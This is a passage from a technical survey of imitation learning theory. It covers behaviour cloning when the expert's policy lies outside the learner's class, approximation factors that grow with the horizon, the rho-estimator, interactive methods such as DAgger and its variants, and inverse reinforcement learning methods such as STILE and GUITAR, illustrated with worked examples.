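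Both methods need a teacher that can still change. For a fixed teacher, Weihs and colleagues proposed ADVISOR, which trains an auxiliary network by imitation alone. Where that network closely matches the teacher, the learner also imitates, and elsewhere it relies mainly on the reward. In the game with the coded door, ADVISOR earned a reward of 1, compared with −0.59 for imitation and 0 for reinforcement learning. When the task was to reach a given point in a simulated building, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 for imitation and 79.0 for reinforcement learning. In a search for household objects, reinforcement learning did slightly better than ADVISOR, at 31.6 per cent to 29.9. Li and colleagues object that relying on the reward wastes the teacher's guidance where the learner cannot follow it.

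Researchers can also use the simulator's state without copying a teacher. In an asymmetric actor-critic, the learner acts on its observations while a second network, the critic, uses the full state to estimate how much reward will follow. Only the learner is used outside the simulator. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) found that DAgger learned much faster than this method at first but levelled off at a lower performance. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses similar estimates to decide how strongly the learner should copy each recorded action. Poddar and colleagues found this second approach very sensitive to the quality and variety of the recorded data.

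### When the record leaves out the actions

A distilled learner has the teacher's actions but not all the information the teacher used to choose them. A learner that watches a video of an expert lacks the actions themselves. It could practise until it can tell which action leads from one observation to the next, then label the video with those actions. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, point out that the learner practises in the situations it reaches itself, so its labels may be wrong in the situations the expert reaches.

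Their algorithm, Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning (FAIL), never guesses the expert's actions. It builds a policy one step at a time. With the policies for earlier steps fixed, it chooses the policy for step h so that the observations at step h + 1 are distributed like the expert's. It measures the difference between the learner's distribution ν and the expert's distribution μ with a class F of test functions:

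max_{f ∈ F} ( E_ν[f(x)] − E_μ[f(x)] ).

This is a game in which one player picks the test function that best exposes the difference and the other picks a policy that makes it small. To get data, the learner follows its earlier policies up to step h, takes a random action and records the next observation. It can then estimate what a candidate policy π would have produced, without running π, by multiplying each record by Kπ(a | x), where K is the number of actions.

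The theory still assumes full observability, realizability, and that F contains the expert's value function. This function gives the expected final cost if the expert takes over from a given observation. If its average is the same over the learner's observations as over the expert's, the expert could take over at that point and achieve the same expected cost as if it had acted from the start.

The cost must depend only on where the episode ends. Otherwise, a learner could swap the expert's actions between two equally common situations, produce the same distribution at the next step, and still incur a higher cost before the episode ends.

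FAIL needs a number of samples that is polynomial in the horizon and the number of actions, and logarithmic in the sizes of the two classes. The number of possible observations does not matter, which is essential for images. A standard calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. With failure probability δ, N practice samples estimate the difference for every policy and test function at once to within about

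√( K log(|Π||F|/δ) / N ).

With ten actions, 1,000 bits to specify a member of each class and δ at 1 per cent, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 1.4 million samples per step, up to a constant factor. Cloning needs no practice, so the missing actions greatly increase the amount of practice required. They also make the known-class assumption more demanding, because somebody has to supply a suitable class of test functions as well as a class of policies.

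A learner that watches an expert can need exponentially fewer samples than one that learns from the reward alone. Suppose a task has 20 two-way choices and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. A learner using blind trial and error has about a million sequences to search. A learner that can see where the expert was after each choice can work out the choices one at a time.

Later work has focused more on unfamiliar situations. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* learns a reward from pairs of successive states, giving higher values to pairs that resemble the expert's. It uses this reward to plan a few metres ahead instead of learning a fixed policy. The researchers trained it on four simulated drives that began within a metre of one point, then tested it from starting positions across a 40-metre square. The planner handled many more of these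 positions than a standard method that learns a policy. However, it needs a model of how the vehicle moves, and the one in this test ignored slipping and suspension.

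## Learning from records when the expert is outside the class

If Π does not contain the expert's policy, as when a small network is trained to copy a much larger one, no number of recorded demonstrations will bring the learner's distance from the expert to zero. The learner can at most come close to the best policy in Π.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how close it can come. Write D²(π) for the squared Hellinger distance between the episodes of a policy π and the expert's episodes. They look for a learner whose policy π̂ satisfies

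D²(π̂) ≤ C · min_{π ∈ Π} D²(π) + e(n),

where e(n) shrinks to zero as the number of demonstrations n grows. The number C is the approximation factor, and more data does not reduce it. If Π contains the expert's policy, the minimum is zero and C has no effect.

Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and the best policy in the class has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert's. With a factor of 5 and unlimited data, the learner's squared distance is at most 0.0005. With a factor equal to the horizon, it can be 0.1. The learner's probability of crashing could then differ from the expert's by up to 32 percentage points, even though the best policy's would differ by at most one point.

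### A thousand mistakes in one rare drive

Rohatgi and colleagues prove, using a class of only two policies, that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss can have a factor of order H. In a driving version of their example, each drive consists of 1,000 choices between two actions, and the expert is deterministic. Policy A copies the expert except in fog, where it tosses a coin for every action. Policy B copies the expert except in rain, where it gets the first action wrong one time in five. Fog occurs in one drive in 20,000 and rain in 15 per cent of drives.

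| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average logarithmic loss per drive | 0.0347 | 0.0335 |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the expert | 0.0001 | 0.032 |
| Drives with at least one mistake | 0.005% | 3% |

With enough demonstrations, cloning picks B, which makes mistakes in 600 times as many drives as A. Each coin toss adds 0.69 to A's loss, so one foggy drive adds 693. Even averaged over 20,000 drives, that is more than B loses in the rain. But the Hellinger distance has a maximum of 2, which a foggy drive reaches after a few wrong actions. If drives were twice as long, A's loss would double but its distance would stay the same, so cloning would pick B even if it failed in twice as many drives. The factor therefore grows in proportion to H.

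The factor can also be unbounded. If A assigned zero probability to the expert's actions in fog, a single foggy drive in the record would make A's loss infinite. Cloning would then pick B, however bad it was, as long as B's loss was finite.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, found the same growth in a smooth class with one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 1. The model writes H bits. The expert writes only ones in a rare context, which occurs one time in H, and fair random bits in the common context. With θ = 0 the model writes fair bits everywhere, so it is wrong only in the rare context. Raising θ makes ones much more likely in the rare context and very slightly more likely in the common one, and maximum likelihood sets θ to 1.

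With 1,000 bits, this raises the probability of a one in the common context from 0.5 to 0.508. Over the whole sequence, that small bias adds up to a squared distance of about 0.06, compared with 0.002 for θ = 0. The change barely helps in the rare context, where the model still hardly ever writes 1,000 ones. With a million bits, the squared distance is still about 0.06, while that of θ = 0 falls to 0.000002. More data or better optimisation would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data and the problem has a single optimum that is easy to find.

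### When the extension really is simple

Foster and colleagues had assumed realizability in 2024, but they added in a footnote that "extension to misspecified policy classes is straightforward". (Foster and Block are also among the authors of the 2025 paper.) Their extension measures the best policy in the class by the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P, Q) = Σ (P(o) − Q(o))² / Q(o),

where P is the expert's distribution over episodes, Q is the policy's, and the sum runs over every possible episode o. The clone's squared Hellinger distance is then at most a constant times

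log(|Π|/δ)/n + min_{π ∈ Π} χ²(π),

where δ is the failure probability and χ²(π) is the divergence for policy π. The horizon does not appear, and there is no bound on individual action probabilities to assume.

But the chi-squared divergence is much stricter than the Hellinger distance. It divides by Q, so it becomes enormous if a policy gives very little probability to something the expert sometimes does. Policy A gives the expert's actions on a foggy drive a probability of 2^(−1000), so its divergence is about 5 × 10^296, while Policy B's is 0.0375. The bound correctly guarantees that cloning will do about as well as B, but the existence of A does not improve that guarantee.

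The remark therefore holds only if some policy in the class gives enough probability to every episode the expert might produce. Limiting the mismatch at each step does not ensure this. In the driving example, the expert's probability for an action is never more than twice A's, but these factors of two multiply over 1,000 steps.

### Limiting the influence of one episode

The information needed to choose A is in the record. Rohatgi and colleagues extract it with the ρ-estimator, a method that the statisticians Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé developed for fitting distributions with an imperfect model. It compares candidate policies in pairs. If an episode has probability q under a policy and q′ under its rival, the episode's score against the policy is

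(√q′ − √q) / (√q′ + √q),

which always lies between −1 and 1. The learner adds up the scores over the record, finds the rival that does each policy the most damage, and picks the policy whose worst total is lowest.

In the driving example, each foggy drive counts 1 point against A, the maximum, and each rainy drive counts 0.056 points against B. But there are 3,000 rainy drives for every foggy one, so 167 points count against B for every point against A, and the learner picks A.

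The transition probabilities cancel under full observability, as in the maximum-likelihood proof. Beyond requiring full observability, the guarantee places no conditions on the expert and holds for any finite class, with a constant factor C, however small the action probabilities are.

The constants are large, though. The proof gives a factor of 68 and an error e(n) of about 272 log(4|Π|/δ)/n, compared with 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n for cloning when the class contains the expert. For the earlier class that takes 1,000 bits to specify, e(n) is about 1.9 out of a possible 2 with 100,000 demonstrations. A guarantee comparable to the one for cloning would need well over a hundred times as many demonstrations. Rohatgi and colleagues state the theorem only up to constants, so a more careful proof might well lower them.

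Computation is the more serious obstacle. A class of 1,000-bit policies contains about 10^602 pairs of policies. With a neural network, the learner would have to search for a policy and its worst rival at the same time, using scores that depend on products of 1,000 probabilities. The logarithmic loss avoids both difficulties because it is a sum of separate terms, one for each action.

### Repairing the logarithmic loss

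Rohatgi and colleagues therefore also tried to improve cloning. They first assume that the expert's probability for an action is never more than W times the probability that any policy in Π gives it. In the driving example, W is 2. Under this assumption, cloning's factor is of order H log W / δ.

The factor of H comes from summing a per-step bound over the H steps of an episode. At each step, the extra logarithmic loss of the best policy is at most about (4 + log W) times the squared Hellinger distance between its action probabilities and the expert's. Averaged over the situations the expert meets, this distance is at most a constant times the distance between the two policies' distributions over whole episodes.

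The division by δ arises because a short record may contain a foggy drive, though this is unlikely, and that one drive can then determine the result. To remove the dependence on δ, the learner splits the record into parts, clones the expert separately on several of them, and uses the ρ-estimator on the remaining data to choose among the clones. If each clone is good with probability at least one half, eight independent clones are all bad with probability at most 1/256. Comparing eight policies is easy, and the factor falls to order H log W.

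A second change removes the assumption about W, but it needs more from the expert. For every recorded action, the learner must know the probability p* that the expert gave to it. A teacher program can report this, though a human driver can't. When scoring a candidate that gave the action probability p, the learner uses

(1 − λ)p + λp*

in place of p, with λ = 1/(H²n). No candidate can then have an infinite loss on an action the expert took, and the factor is of order H log(Hn), again with a division by δ that splitting the record can remove. With 1,000 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, log(Hn) is 18, so a best squared distance of 0.0001 could still grow to about 1.8, ignoring constants. The repair prevents an infinite factor, but it does not make the guarantee useful at that scale.

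Mixing in the expert's probability for the whole episode works much better. If the learner scores each drive by the average of the candidate's probability and the expert's, A's loss on a foggy drive is at most log 2, or 0.69, instead of 693. A's average loss falls to 0.00003 and B's only to 0.016, so the learner picks A. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a constant factor for this method. However, the loss can no longer be written as a sum over steps, and they expect that no efficient algorithm minimises it in general.

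### The limit for losses summed over steps

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no loss for single actions, logarithmic or otherwise, can reduce the factor below order H in general if the class has a separate set of rules for every step and the learner must choose from that class. Their proof covers any learner that fixes its policy one step at a time, knowing the expert's exact policy up to the current step but not beyond it, so the learner effectively has unlimited data.

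The proof turns learning into a guessing game. The expert has a secret string of H bits and plays its bits in order, ignoring the context, which is another string of H bits drawn at random. The learner chooses a string for each step. Its policy at that step plays the corresponding bit of the chosen string, but fails if the context equals that string or the earlier actions do not match it.

A learner that chose the secret string at every step would fail in only one of the 2^H contexts. But when it chooses a string for step h, it has only the first h bits of the secret and must guess the rest. Whenever the next bit differs from its guess, it must switch to a different string, and each new string adds another context where it fails. With 20 steps, the learner uses about ten different strings on average, so it fails in about ten contexts, while the best policy fails in one.

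The theorem is a weaker practical warning than the foggy-drive example because its best policy has a squared distance of order 2^(−H). For 1,000 steps, that is about 10^(−301), and a thousand times that is still negligible. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a stronger construction exists. The theorem also does not directly cover language models, which use the same weights at every position. The one-parameter example of Jiang and colleagues shows that the logarithmic loss can have a factor of order H even with shared weights, but it does not rule out a better loss.

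### What a fast algorithm can achieve

The ρ-estimator has a constant factor but is slow, and cloning is fast but has a factor of order H. To find out whether any algorithm can be both fast and accurate, Rohatgi and colleagues study a simple class called autoregressive linear models. Each model gives the next action a probability proportional to

exp(⟨θ, φ⟩),

where φ is a known list of d numbers describing the context and the actions so far, including the candidate action, and θ is a list of d weights to learn. The last layer of a language model has the same form, except that training also determines φ. Minimising the logarithmic loss over θ is easy, and if the expert belongs to the class, a fast algorithm learns its policy from a number of demonstrations roughly proportional to d.

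If the expert is outside the class, the learning problem can contain a cryptographic problem called learning parity with noise. In that problem, the solver must find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. The solver sees many random strings, each labeled by whether the number of ones in those positions is odd, but a fixed fraction of the labels, such as a quarter, are wrong. The fastest known method takes nearly exponential time in the length of the string, and Rohatgi and colleagues assume that no method is substantially faster.

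The expert receives such a string as its context and takes many actions, each of which agrees with the true label slightly more than half the time. If it takes 10,000 actions and the agreement rate is 50.5 per cent, any one action gives almost no information about the label, so a linear model with small weights and very many features can approximate the expert well. But an episode contains 5,050 agreeing actions on average, while chance alone would give 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the whole episode does give evidence about the label. A learner with a small approximation factor would have to capture that evidence, and its policy would then reveal the secret set.

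So if the puzzle is as hard as assumed, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor for these models, or even a factor that grows like a power of log H, even if the learner may return a policy from outside the class. The proof does not apply when the learner knows the expert's action probabilities, and it does not rule out a factor such as √H.

With only two actions, more computing time can reduce the factor. Rohatgi and colleagues cut each episode into blocks of K steps, learn each block with a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator, and join the results. Each block has a constant factor, so the factor for the whole episode is of order H/K. If K is fixed and the weights and features are bounded, the computing time is polynomial in the horizon, but it grows very quickly with K. With 1,000 steps and K = 10, the factor is about 100 and the time is of order e^100, or 10^43 operations,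 ignoring constants and logarithms. The method is mainly evidence that the factor of H is not an absolute limit.

### From H to its square root

Rohatgi and colleagues asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve a factor of H^c for some c below 1. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues proved that one can. For linear models with two actions and bounded weights and features, their algorithm achieves a factor of order √H or d, whichever is smaller. With H = 1,000 steps, √H is about 32, so up to constants, a best squared distance of 0.0001 grows to about 0.003 instead of the 0.1 that a factor of H would give.

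The algorithm limits the influence of episodes like the foggy drive. During training, every episode pulls the weights θ in some direction, and an episode that the best policy fits badly can pull with a strength of order H. The algorithm gives less weight to the few episodes that pull exceptionally hard. This reweighting also removes some of the pull towards a good solution, so the algorithm adds back a fraction τ of the original, unweighted pull.

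If a share α of episodes is exceptional, the resulting error is of order

α/τ + τHα.

Lowering τ increases the first term and decreases the second. The two terms are equal at τ = 1/√H, where each is √H · α. With 1,000 steps, their total is about 63α at that value of τ, compared with 1,001α at τ = 1.

The factor √H applies only to what Jiang and colleagues call excess mass, the amount by which the expert's probability for an episode exceeds twice the policy's, summed over episodes. If some policy in the class gives every episode at least half the expert's probability, it has no excess mass, and the learner does as well as that policy up to a constant factor. In the driving example, almost all of A's excess mass comes from drives in fog, because A matches the expert on every other drive.

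Jiang and colleagues also show that √H is the limit for fast algorithms that must return a policy from the class, if d can be arbitrarily large. This proof assumes that the hardest problems in NP have no fast randomised solution, which is a more standard assumption than the one about noisy parities. The proof uses the choice of θ to encode one such problem, which is to label the points of a graph so that neighbours are consistent. They leave open whether a fast algorithm can do better when d is small, and whether it can do better by returning a policy from outside the class.

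### Does the problem come from the choice of distance?

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor of H is an artefact of the Hellinger distance. They measure both the learner and the best policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(o) log(P(o)/Q(o)),

with P and Q as before. Minimising the average logarithmic loss is the same as minimising this quantity. The KL divergence of an episode is also exactly the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the expert's histories. The Hellinger distance has no such exact rule, and converting between steps and episodes is what introduced the factor of H.

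Xu and colleagues obtain an approximation factor for cloning that does not depend on the horizon H. H appears instead in the error e(n), which is of order H log|Π|/n when the same rules apply at every step. They prove that this dependence is unavoidable, but prefer it to having H in the approximation factor because more demonstrations reduce e(n). Their theorem, like Rohatgi and colleagues' analysis of cloning, requires a bound on how far the expert's action probabilities can exceed the policy's.

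The theorem is useful for predicting the logarithmic loss, but it does not make the car drive better. Since the expert in the driving example is deterministic, each policy's KL divergence equals its average loss, which is 0.0347 for A and 0.0335 for B. By this measure B is the best policy in the class, and cloning succeeds by choosing it, yet B makes mistakes in 600 times as many drives as A. Xu and colleagues can convert a small KL divergence into a bound on lost reward, but for B that bound is 13 per cent of the maximum reward, whereas A loses at most 0.005 per cent. The factor of H therefore still matters for reward, even though it does not appear when policies are judged by KL divergence.

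The Hellinger guarantee also has a limit, which matters most in long tasks. Suppose the expert takes each of two actions half the time, and the best policy in the class takes one of them 60 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over episodes is 1.99, and the maximum is 2. Multiplying 1.99 by even 1.01 gives a bound above 2, which every policy meets. For this kind of reason, Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that their definition suits the training of language models, where even the best model in the class may be far from the distribution of human text.

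A policy far from the expert's may still earn nearly the same reward if its mistakes are harmless. A fixed record without rewards does not show which mistakes are harmless, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner whose policy class excludes the expert's policy has to interact with the environment to find out.

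## Acting and asking when exact imitation is impossible

A learner that is bound to make some mistakes can find out about them by asking the expert what to do in the situations it gets into, or by trying actions in the environment and seeing where they lead. The expert's answers show where the learner goes wrong, but not always how much an error worsens the outcome for a learner that cannot do what the expert would do next.

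### Chasing the expert's answers

Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, give a small example in which asking the expert leads the learner back and forth between two policies. In a ten-step version, the first action takes the learner into a left or a right corridor, where it stays. At each of the other nine steps it must press the button on the opposite side, and it loses a point for a wrong press. The expert goes left and then presses "right" nine times. The learner's class Π contains only "always left" and "always right".

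Cloning picks "always right", which matches nine of the expert's ten actions. But that policy enters the right corridor, where "right" is always the incorrect action, and loses nine points. If the learner then asks the expert about the states it reached, every answer is "left". "Always left" fits all those answers, but it enters the left corridor and loses nine points there.

Theorists treat DAgger-style questioning as a game over T rounds. In round t the learner runs a policy π_t, and F_t(π) is the share of the states visited by π_t in which policy π disagrees with the expert. The learner's online regret is

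Reg = Σ_t F_t(π_t) − min_{π ∈ Π} Σ_t F_t(π).

It compares the policies the learner ran with the best single policy for the same states. If the learner finally picks one of its T policies at random, its expected loss of reward is at most

μH · ( min_{π ∈ Π} (1/T) Σ_t F_t(π) + Reg/T ),

where μ is the recoverability parameter and H the horizon.

In the corridors, the learner disagrees with the expert in at least 90 per cent of the states it visits, whichever policy it runs. Exactly one of the two policies agrees with the expert in any state, so the better one disagrees in at most half of the visited states. The online regret is therefore at least 0.4 per round, however long the learner keeps questioning the expert. Li and Zhang conclude that a learner that can only run policies from Π cannot in general drive its regret per round to zero.

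Mixing the policies avoids this problem. A learner that tosses a coin at every step to choose a policy presses the right button half the time and loses 4.5 points on average. A single toss at the start of the episode doesn't help, because either policy then loses nine points. Average disagreement is linear in the mixing weights, so standard online optimisation methods apply, and their total regret grows only as √T.

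The simplest of these methods store a weight for every policy, which is impossible when the class is large. Li and Zhang also give a fast algorithm, which relies on a routine that finds the policy in Π that best fits a labelled dataset. The algorithm's guarantee requires a small set of states that includes, for every two policies in the class, at least one state on which they disagree. Few classes are known to have such a set.

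### Training on made-up examples

*Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) removes that restriction. In each round of its algorithm, MFTPL-P, the learner trains several policies, each on all the expert's answers so far and its own batch of made-up examples, which pair a state with a random action. At every step of an episode, the learner picks one of these policies at random and follows it. It then asks the expert about some of the states it visited and adds the answers to the data. The made-up examples keep the policies different, so new answers change the mixture of policies gradually instead of switching the learner abruptly from one policy to another.

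The states in the made-up examples must come from a distribution that covers everywhere the learner might go. No mixture of policies may visit a state more than 1/σ times as often as this distribution produces it. To bring the regret's share of the loss below ε, the learner then needs about

μ²H² √(A log|Π|) / (ε² √σ)

answers from the expert, where A is the number of actions. If σ is 1/10,000, the last factor multiplies the number of answers by 100. Drawing camera images uniformly at random would cover every policy but make σ astronomically small. A better distribution requires some knowledge of where the policies go before anyone has run them.

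In their experiments, Li and Zhang took these states from earlier DAgger runs, which they acknowledge gave the algorithm an unfair advantage. So they also tested Bootstrap-DAgger, which uses no made-up examples and trains each policy on a random resample of the expert's answers. They ran the tests on four simulated robots, with 50 questions to the expert per round. With five policies, Bootstrap-DAgger beat DAgger and cloning in every case but one, where it tied with DAgger. The differences were clearest when the learner's network was too small to represent the expert's policy. Training Bootstrap-DAgger took about twice as long as training DAgger.

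In a follow-up test, one policy trained on the data that the five had gathered did as well as the five together, while five policies trained on DAgger's data did no better than DAgger. So the mixture helps by leading the learner to ask more useful questions. However, the theorem covers only actions from a finite list, and these robots had continuous actions.

### Learning values from the expert's answers

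A small network that can't represent the expert's policy may still be able to represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward if the learner takes a given action in a given state and the expert acts from then on. This function can be much simpler than the policy, for example when the expert chooses between equally good actions by an intricate rule. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) assume that the learner has a class of value functions that contains the expert's.

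The OVI algorithm learns the policy for one step of the episode at a time. It runs the policies already learned for the earlier steps and asks the expert which action to take in the states it reaches. It then looks for the value function that gives the expert's actions the highest values relative to the learner's, shifts the learner towards actions with high values under that function, and repeats.

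The number of questions to the expert depends on the size of the value class, not the size of any policy class. If the total reward is at most 1, it also grows as H⁵/ε⁴, where H is the number of steps and ε is the error. For ten steps and an error of 0.1, that factor is a billion. A variant lowers the factor for questions to 100,000, but the number of practice runs still grows with the larger factor.

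OVI cannot work from recorded demonstrations alone. Suppose two actions have the same value and the expert always takes the first. A learner that chooses only by value may take the second and reach a state that appears in no demonstration. Viano and colleagues construct a pair of three-state tasks and show that any offline method that chooses actions by their values loses at least 0.25 on one of them, even with unlimited demonstrations.

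They also tested OVI on four control tasks, using an expert network with 64 units per layer and learner networks with 2 to 64. Cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks when the learner had 64 units per layer, but did worse as its network shrank. OVI still did well with two units per layer.

### Advice that the learner cannot follow

OVI assumes that the learner can carry out whatever action the value function selects. This assumption is reasonable for a small network in a simulator but not for a worn robot. Li and Zhang describe a novice skier learning from an expert who takes a fast slope. One policy in the class takes an easy slope and loses 1 point over 100 steps. The other follows the expert onto the fast slope, misses the first turn, which no policy in the class can make, and loses 99 points.

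The two policies differ only at the top, where the expert always answers "fast slope". A learner with low online regret must therefore settle on the policy that loses 99 points. It would do so even if the expert reported the exact cost of every action, because that cost assumes the expert takes over afterwards, which makes it 0 for the fast slope and 1 for the easy slope. The bound on the loss still holds, but it allows a loss this large.

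### A game between a policy and a reward

To learn that it will miss the turn, the learner has to ski. But it never observes the rewards, so it also needs a way to score what happens. Inverse reinforcement learning infers one from the demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues treat it as a game:

min_{π ∈ Π} max_{r ∈ R} J(π*, r) − J(π, r),

where R is a class of reward functions and J(π, r) is the expected total reward of policy π under r. One player picks the reward function under which the expert π* most outperforms the learner, and the other picks a policy that makes this difference small. If R contains the true reward, the difference also bounds the learner's true loss. For driving, R might include functions that reward staying near the centre of the lane and obeying the speed limit.

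In practice, the two players take turns. The first adjusts the reward function slightly to favour behaviour that distinguishes the demonstrations from the learner's own episodes. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to improve its policy under the new reward.

The result depends heavily on R. If R contains only the skier's true reward, the game's solution is the easy slope, which has a difference of 1, compared with 99 for the fast slope. If R contains every function that scores states and actions between 0 and 1, it includes one that rewards only doing exactly what the expert does. The easy slope then has a difference of 100 and the fast slope 99, so the game's solution is the fast slope.

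### Comparing every pair of policies

With unlimited computing time, the learner could compare its policies directly. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose an algorithm that does this, Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning (STILE). It assumes the learner knows how the environment responds to every action, so the learner can calculate d^π, the distribution over states and actions that a policy π would produce.

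For every pair of policies, STILE finds the test function, with values between −1 and 1, whose averages under the two policies differ most. For each of these functions, it then compares every policy's average with the average in the expert's record, and it picks the policy whose largest difference is smallest.

Their Theorem 3.1 is for endless tasks in which each later step counts for less by a factor γ, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon. With N recorded pairs of states and actions and a failure probability of δ, the loss is at most

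3/(1 − γ) · min_{π ∈ Π} ‖d^π − d^{π*}‖₁ + Õ( 1/(1 − γ) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/N) ),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences in probability and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The first term grows only in proportion to the horizon. It also counts the consequences of a mistake, because d^π describes the states that the policy itself would reach.

No policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if some policy in the class is within a distance of 1/3 of the expert. On the ski slope, both policies are close to the maximum distance of 2 from the expert. The second term is also large. With the constants in the proof, it is about 47% of the maximum loss for a 1,000-bit class and 100,000 recorded pairs.

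Like the ρ-estimator, STILE is impractical for large classes because it has to compare too many pairs of policies. STILE also requires known dynamics, and a learner that has to discover them can need exponentially many queries. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound for tasks with H two-way decisions and a class of C policies, where C can be as large as 2^H. To come within 1/4 of the best possible reward, the learner needs on the order of C queries to either the expert or a simulator. With 30 decisions, that can be about a billion queries. The bound holds even if the learner sees the true rewards and the expert reports the exact value of every action.

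*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the expert in this construction is optimal and that some policy in Π performs just as well, so the class is adequate for the task. However, the learner cannot find that policy quickly, even with the expert's help.

### How much the class can improve on itself

A guarantee for a fast algorithm therefore needs a further assumption. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use one about how well the policies in Π can improve on each other. Let A_r^π(s, a) be the advantage of action a in state s, meaning the expected gain in total reward under r from taking a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. The reward-agnostic policy completeness error is

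ε_Π = max_{π ∈ Π, r ∈ R} ( E_s[ max_a A_r^π(s, a) ] − max_{π′ ∈ Π} E_s[ A_r^π(s, π′) ] ),

where s is drawn from the states the expert visits and A_r^π(s, π′) is the average advantage of the actions π′ takes in s. The first term is the gain available to a learner that could choose any action in every state. The second is the largest gain that a policy in the class can achieve.

Suppose the expert turns left at half the junctions on its route and right at the other half, but every policy in the class either always turns left or always turns right. Each wrong turn loses 1 point. If the learner currently always turns left, choosing freely at each junction would gain 0.5 points per junction on average, while switching to "always right" would gain nothing, so the error is 0.5. If a wrong turn lost only 0.01 points, the error would be 0.005, although the policies would disagree with the expert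 just as often. However, the definition takes the worst case over R, so a single reward function in R with the 1-point penalty brings the error back to 0.5.

The GUITAR algorithm (Guiding Imitators with Arbitrary Resets) searches for a policy backwards from the last step. For each step, it restarts the learner in recorded states, tries different actions there, and continues with the rules it has already chosen for the later steps. It makes these choices one step at a time, so the learner does not have to search through whole sequences.

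GUITAR also evaluates each action by what the learner will do next, not what the expert would do. In the ski-slope example, with the true reward, it predicts that the learner would miss the turn, so it chooses the easy slope at the top.

With unlimited demonstrations, the learner's loss after n rounds is at most

Hε_Π + H²α + H√(log|R|/n),

where α is the error of the policy search. More practice reduces the last two terms but not the first. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues say that the algorithm avoids quadratically compounding errors if ε_Π stays constant as the horizon grows. That is a statement about growth rates. Each step is worth at most 1, so no policy can lose more than H, and the bound is informative only if ε_Π is well below 1 and α well below 1/H.

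### Where to restart the learner

The expert's states are natural places to restart a learner that can do everything the expert does. Other learners may waste practice on these states. A humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to get there. Or a robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole, as the expert does, and then fail to insert it because it has no sense of touch.

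Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add states from other sources, such as mediocre demonstrations by a robot with the same body. Ideally, these states cover the ones visited by the best policy in Π. The coefficient C_B measures this coverage as the largest ratio, over all states, of how often that policy visits a state to how often the state occurs in the extra data.

Their bound supports this idea only in part. With N expert samples and M extra ones, the extra data improve the bound if

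C_B · (1 + √(c/(N + M))) < 1 + √(c/N),

where c is log(|Π||R|/δ). Suppose c is 700. With 100 expert samples and 10,000 extra ones, C_B can be as high as 2.9. With 100,000 expert samples, it must be below 1.09 however much extra data there is. Since C_B is never below 1, extra data cannot improve the bound at all once expert data are unlimited. The inequality thus captures the benefit of having more samples, but it leaves out the problem of states that the learner cannot reach.

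The experiments address that problem by comparing three versions of the same method. One restarts the learner at the normal starting point, one in the expert's states, and one in states visited by a policy that the learner could carry out.

A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The expert scored 1.0 by taking the upper corridor, but a barrier blocked that corridor for the learner, which could score at most 0.9 by taking the lower one. With 100,000 recorded samples from each source, only the learner that restarted in reachable states learned to solve the maze through practice.

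A time limit ended the learner's episodes after 50 steps, too early to reach the second half of the maze. The learner again learned faster when restarted in reachable states than in the expert's states, but the difference was smaller than with the barrier.

**A different body.** The researchers changed the limbs and joints of a simulated humanoid and a four-legged robot. For example, they made the humanoid's right thigh 50 per cent thicker and changed the range of its left knee from [−160, −2] degrees to [−100, 50] degrees. The learner's body did not fit the expert's postures, so the learner could not restart in the expert's states. Restarting in states recorded with the new body made learning faster than always starting from the beginning. Cloning did poorly throughout.

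These conditions favour the method. The reachable states came from the best policy the learner could carry out, which the researchers had obtained by training another agent in the learner's maze or body. Anyone who already has such a policy has little need for imitation. In the blocked maze, the researchers also gave the reward function only the robot's horizontal position so that it would not penalise the learner for taking the other corridor, which in effect told the learner which difference from the expert was harmless.

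Full coverage may not be necessary, though. In two larger mazes without any added obstacle, restarting only in states from demonstrations of fewer than 500 steps worked about as well as restarting in states from all the demonstrations. Restarting only in states from the longer demonstrations failed.

### Checking the condition and paying for practice

Nobody can calculate ε_Π for a neural network, because its definition takes a maximum over every policy and every reward function. The proof uses the error only for the policies and rewards that occur during training. In a simulator with few actions, one could estimate that error by restarting in the expert's states and trying every action. But finding the best improvement within Π is a hard search, and the estimate is available only after the learner has trained. The bound for questioning the expert cannot be evaluated in advance either, because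 its first term depends on the states the learner visits.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their condition also does not account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake. On a cliff path, where nobody recovers from a fall, ε_Π may not reflect the danger. They leave open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure for a learner that cannot act as the expert does.

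Restarting partway through an episode is another obstacle outside a simulator, since no one can place a real car in the middle of a skid. One substitute was to let a cloned policy act until a random point in the episode and have the learner start practicing there. This worked only as well as the clone did. For a simulated humanoid with 100 recorded samples, the clone was poor and these starting points brought no visible benefit.

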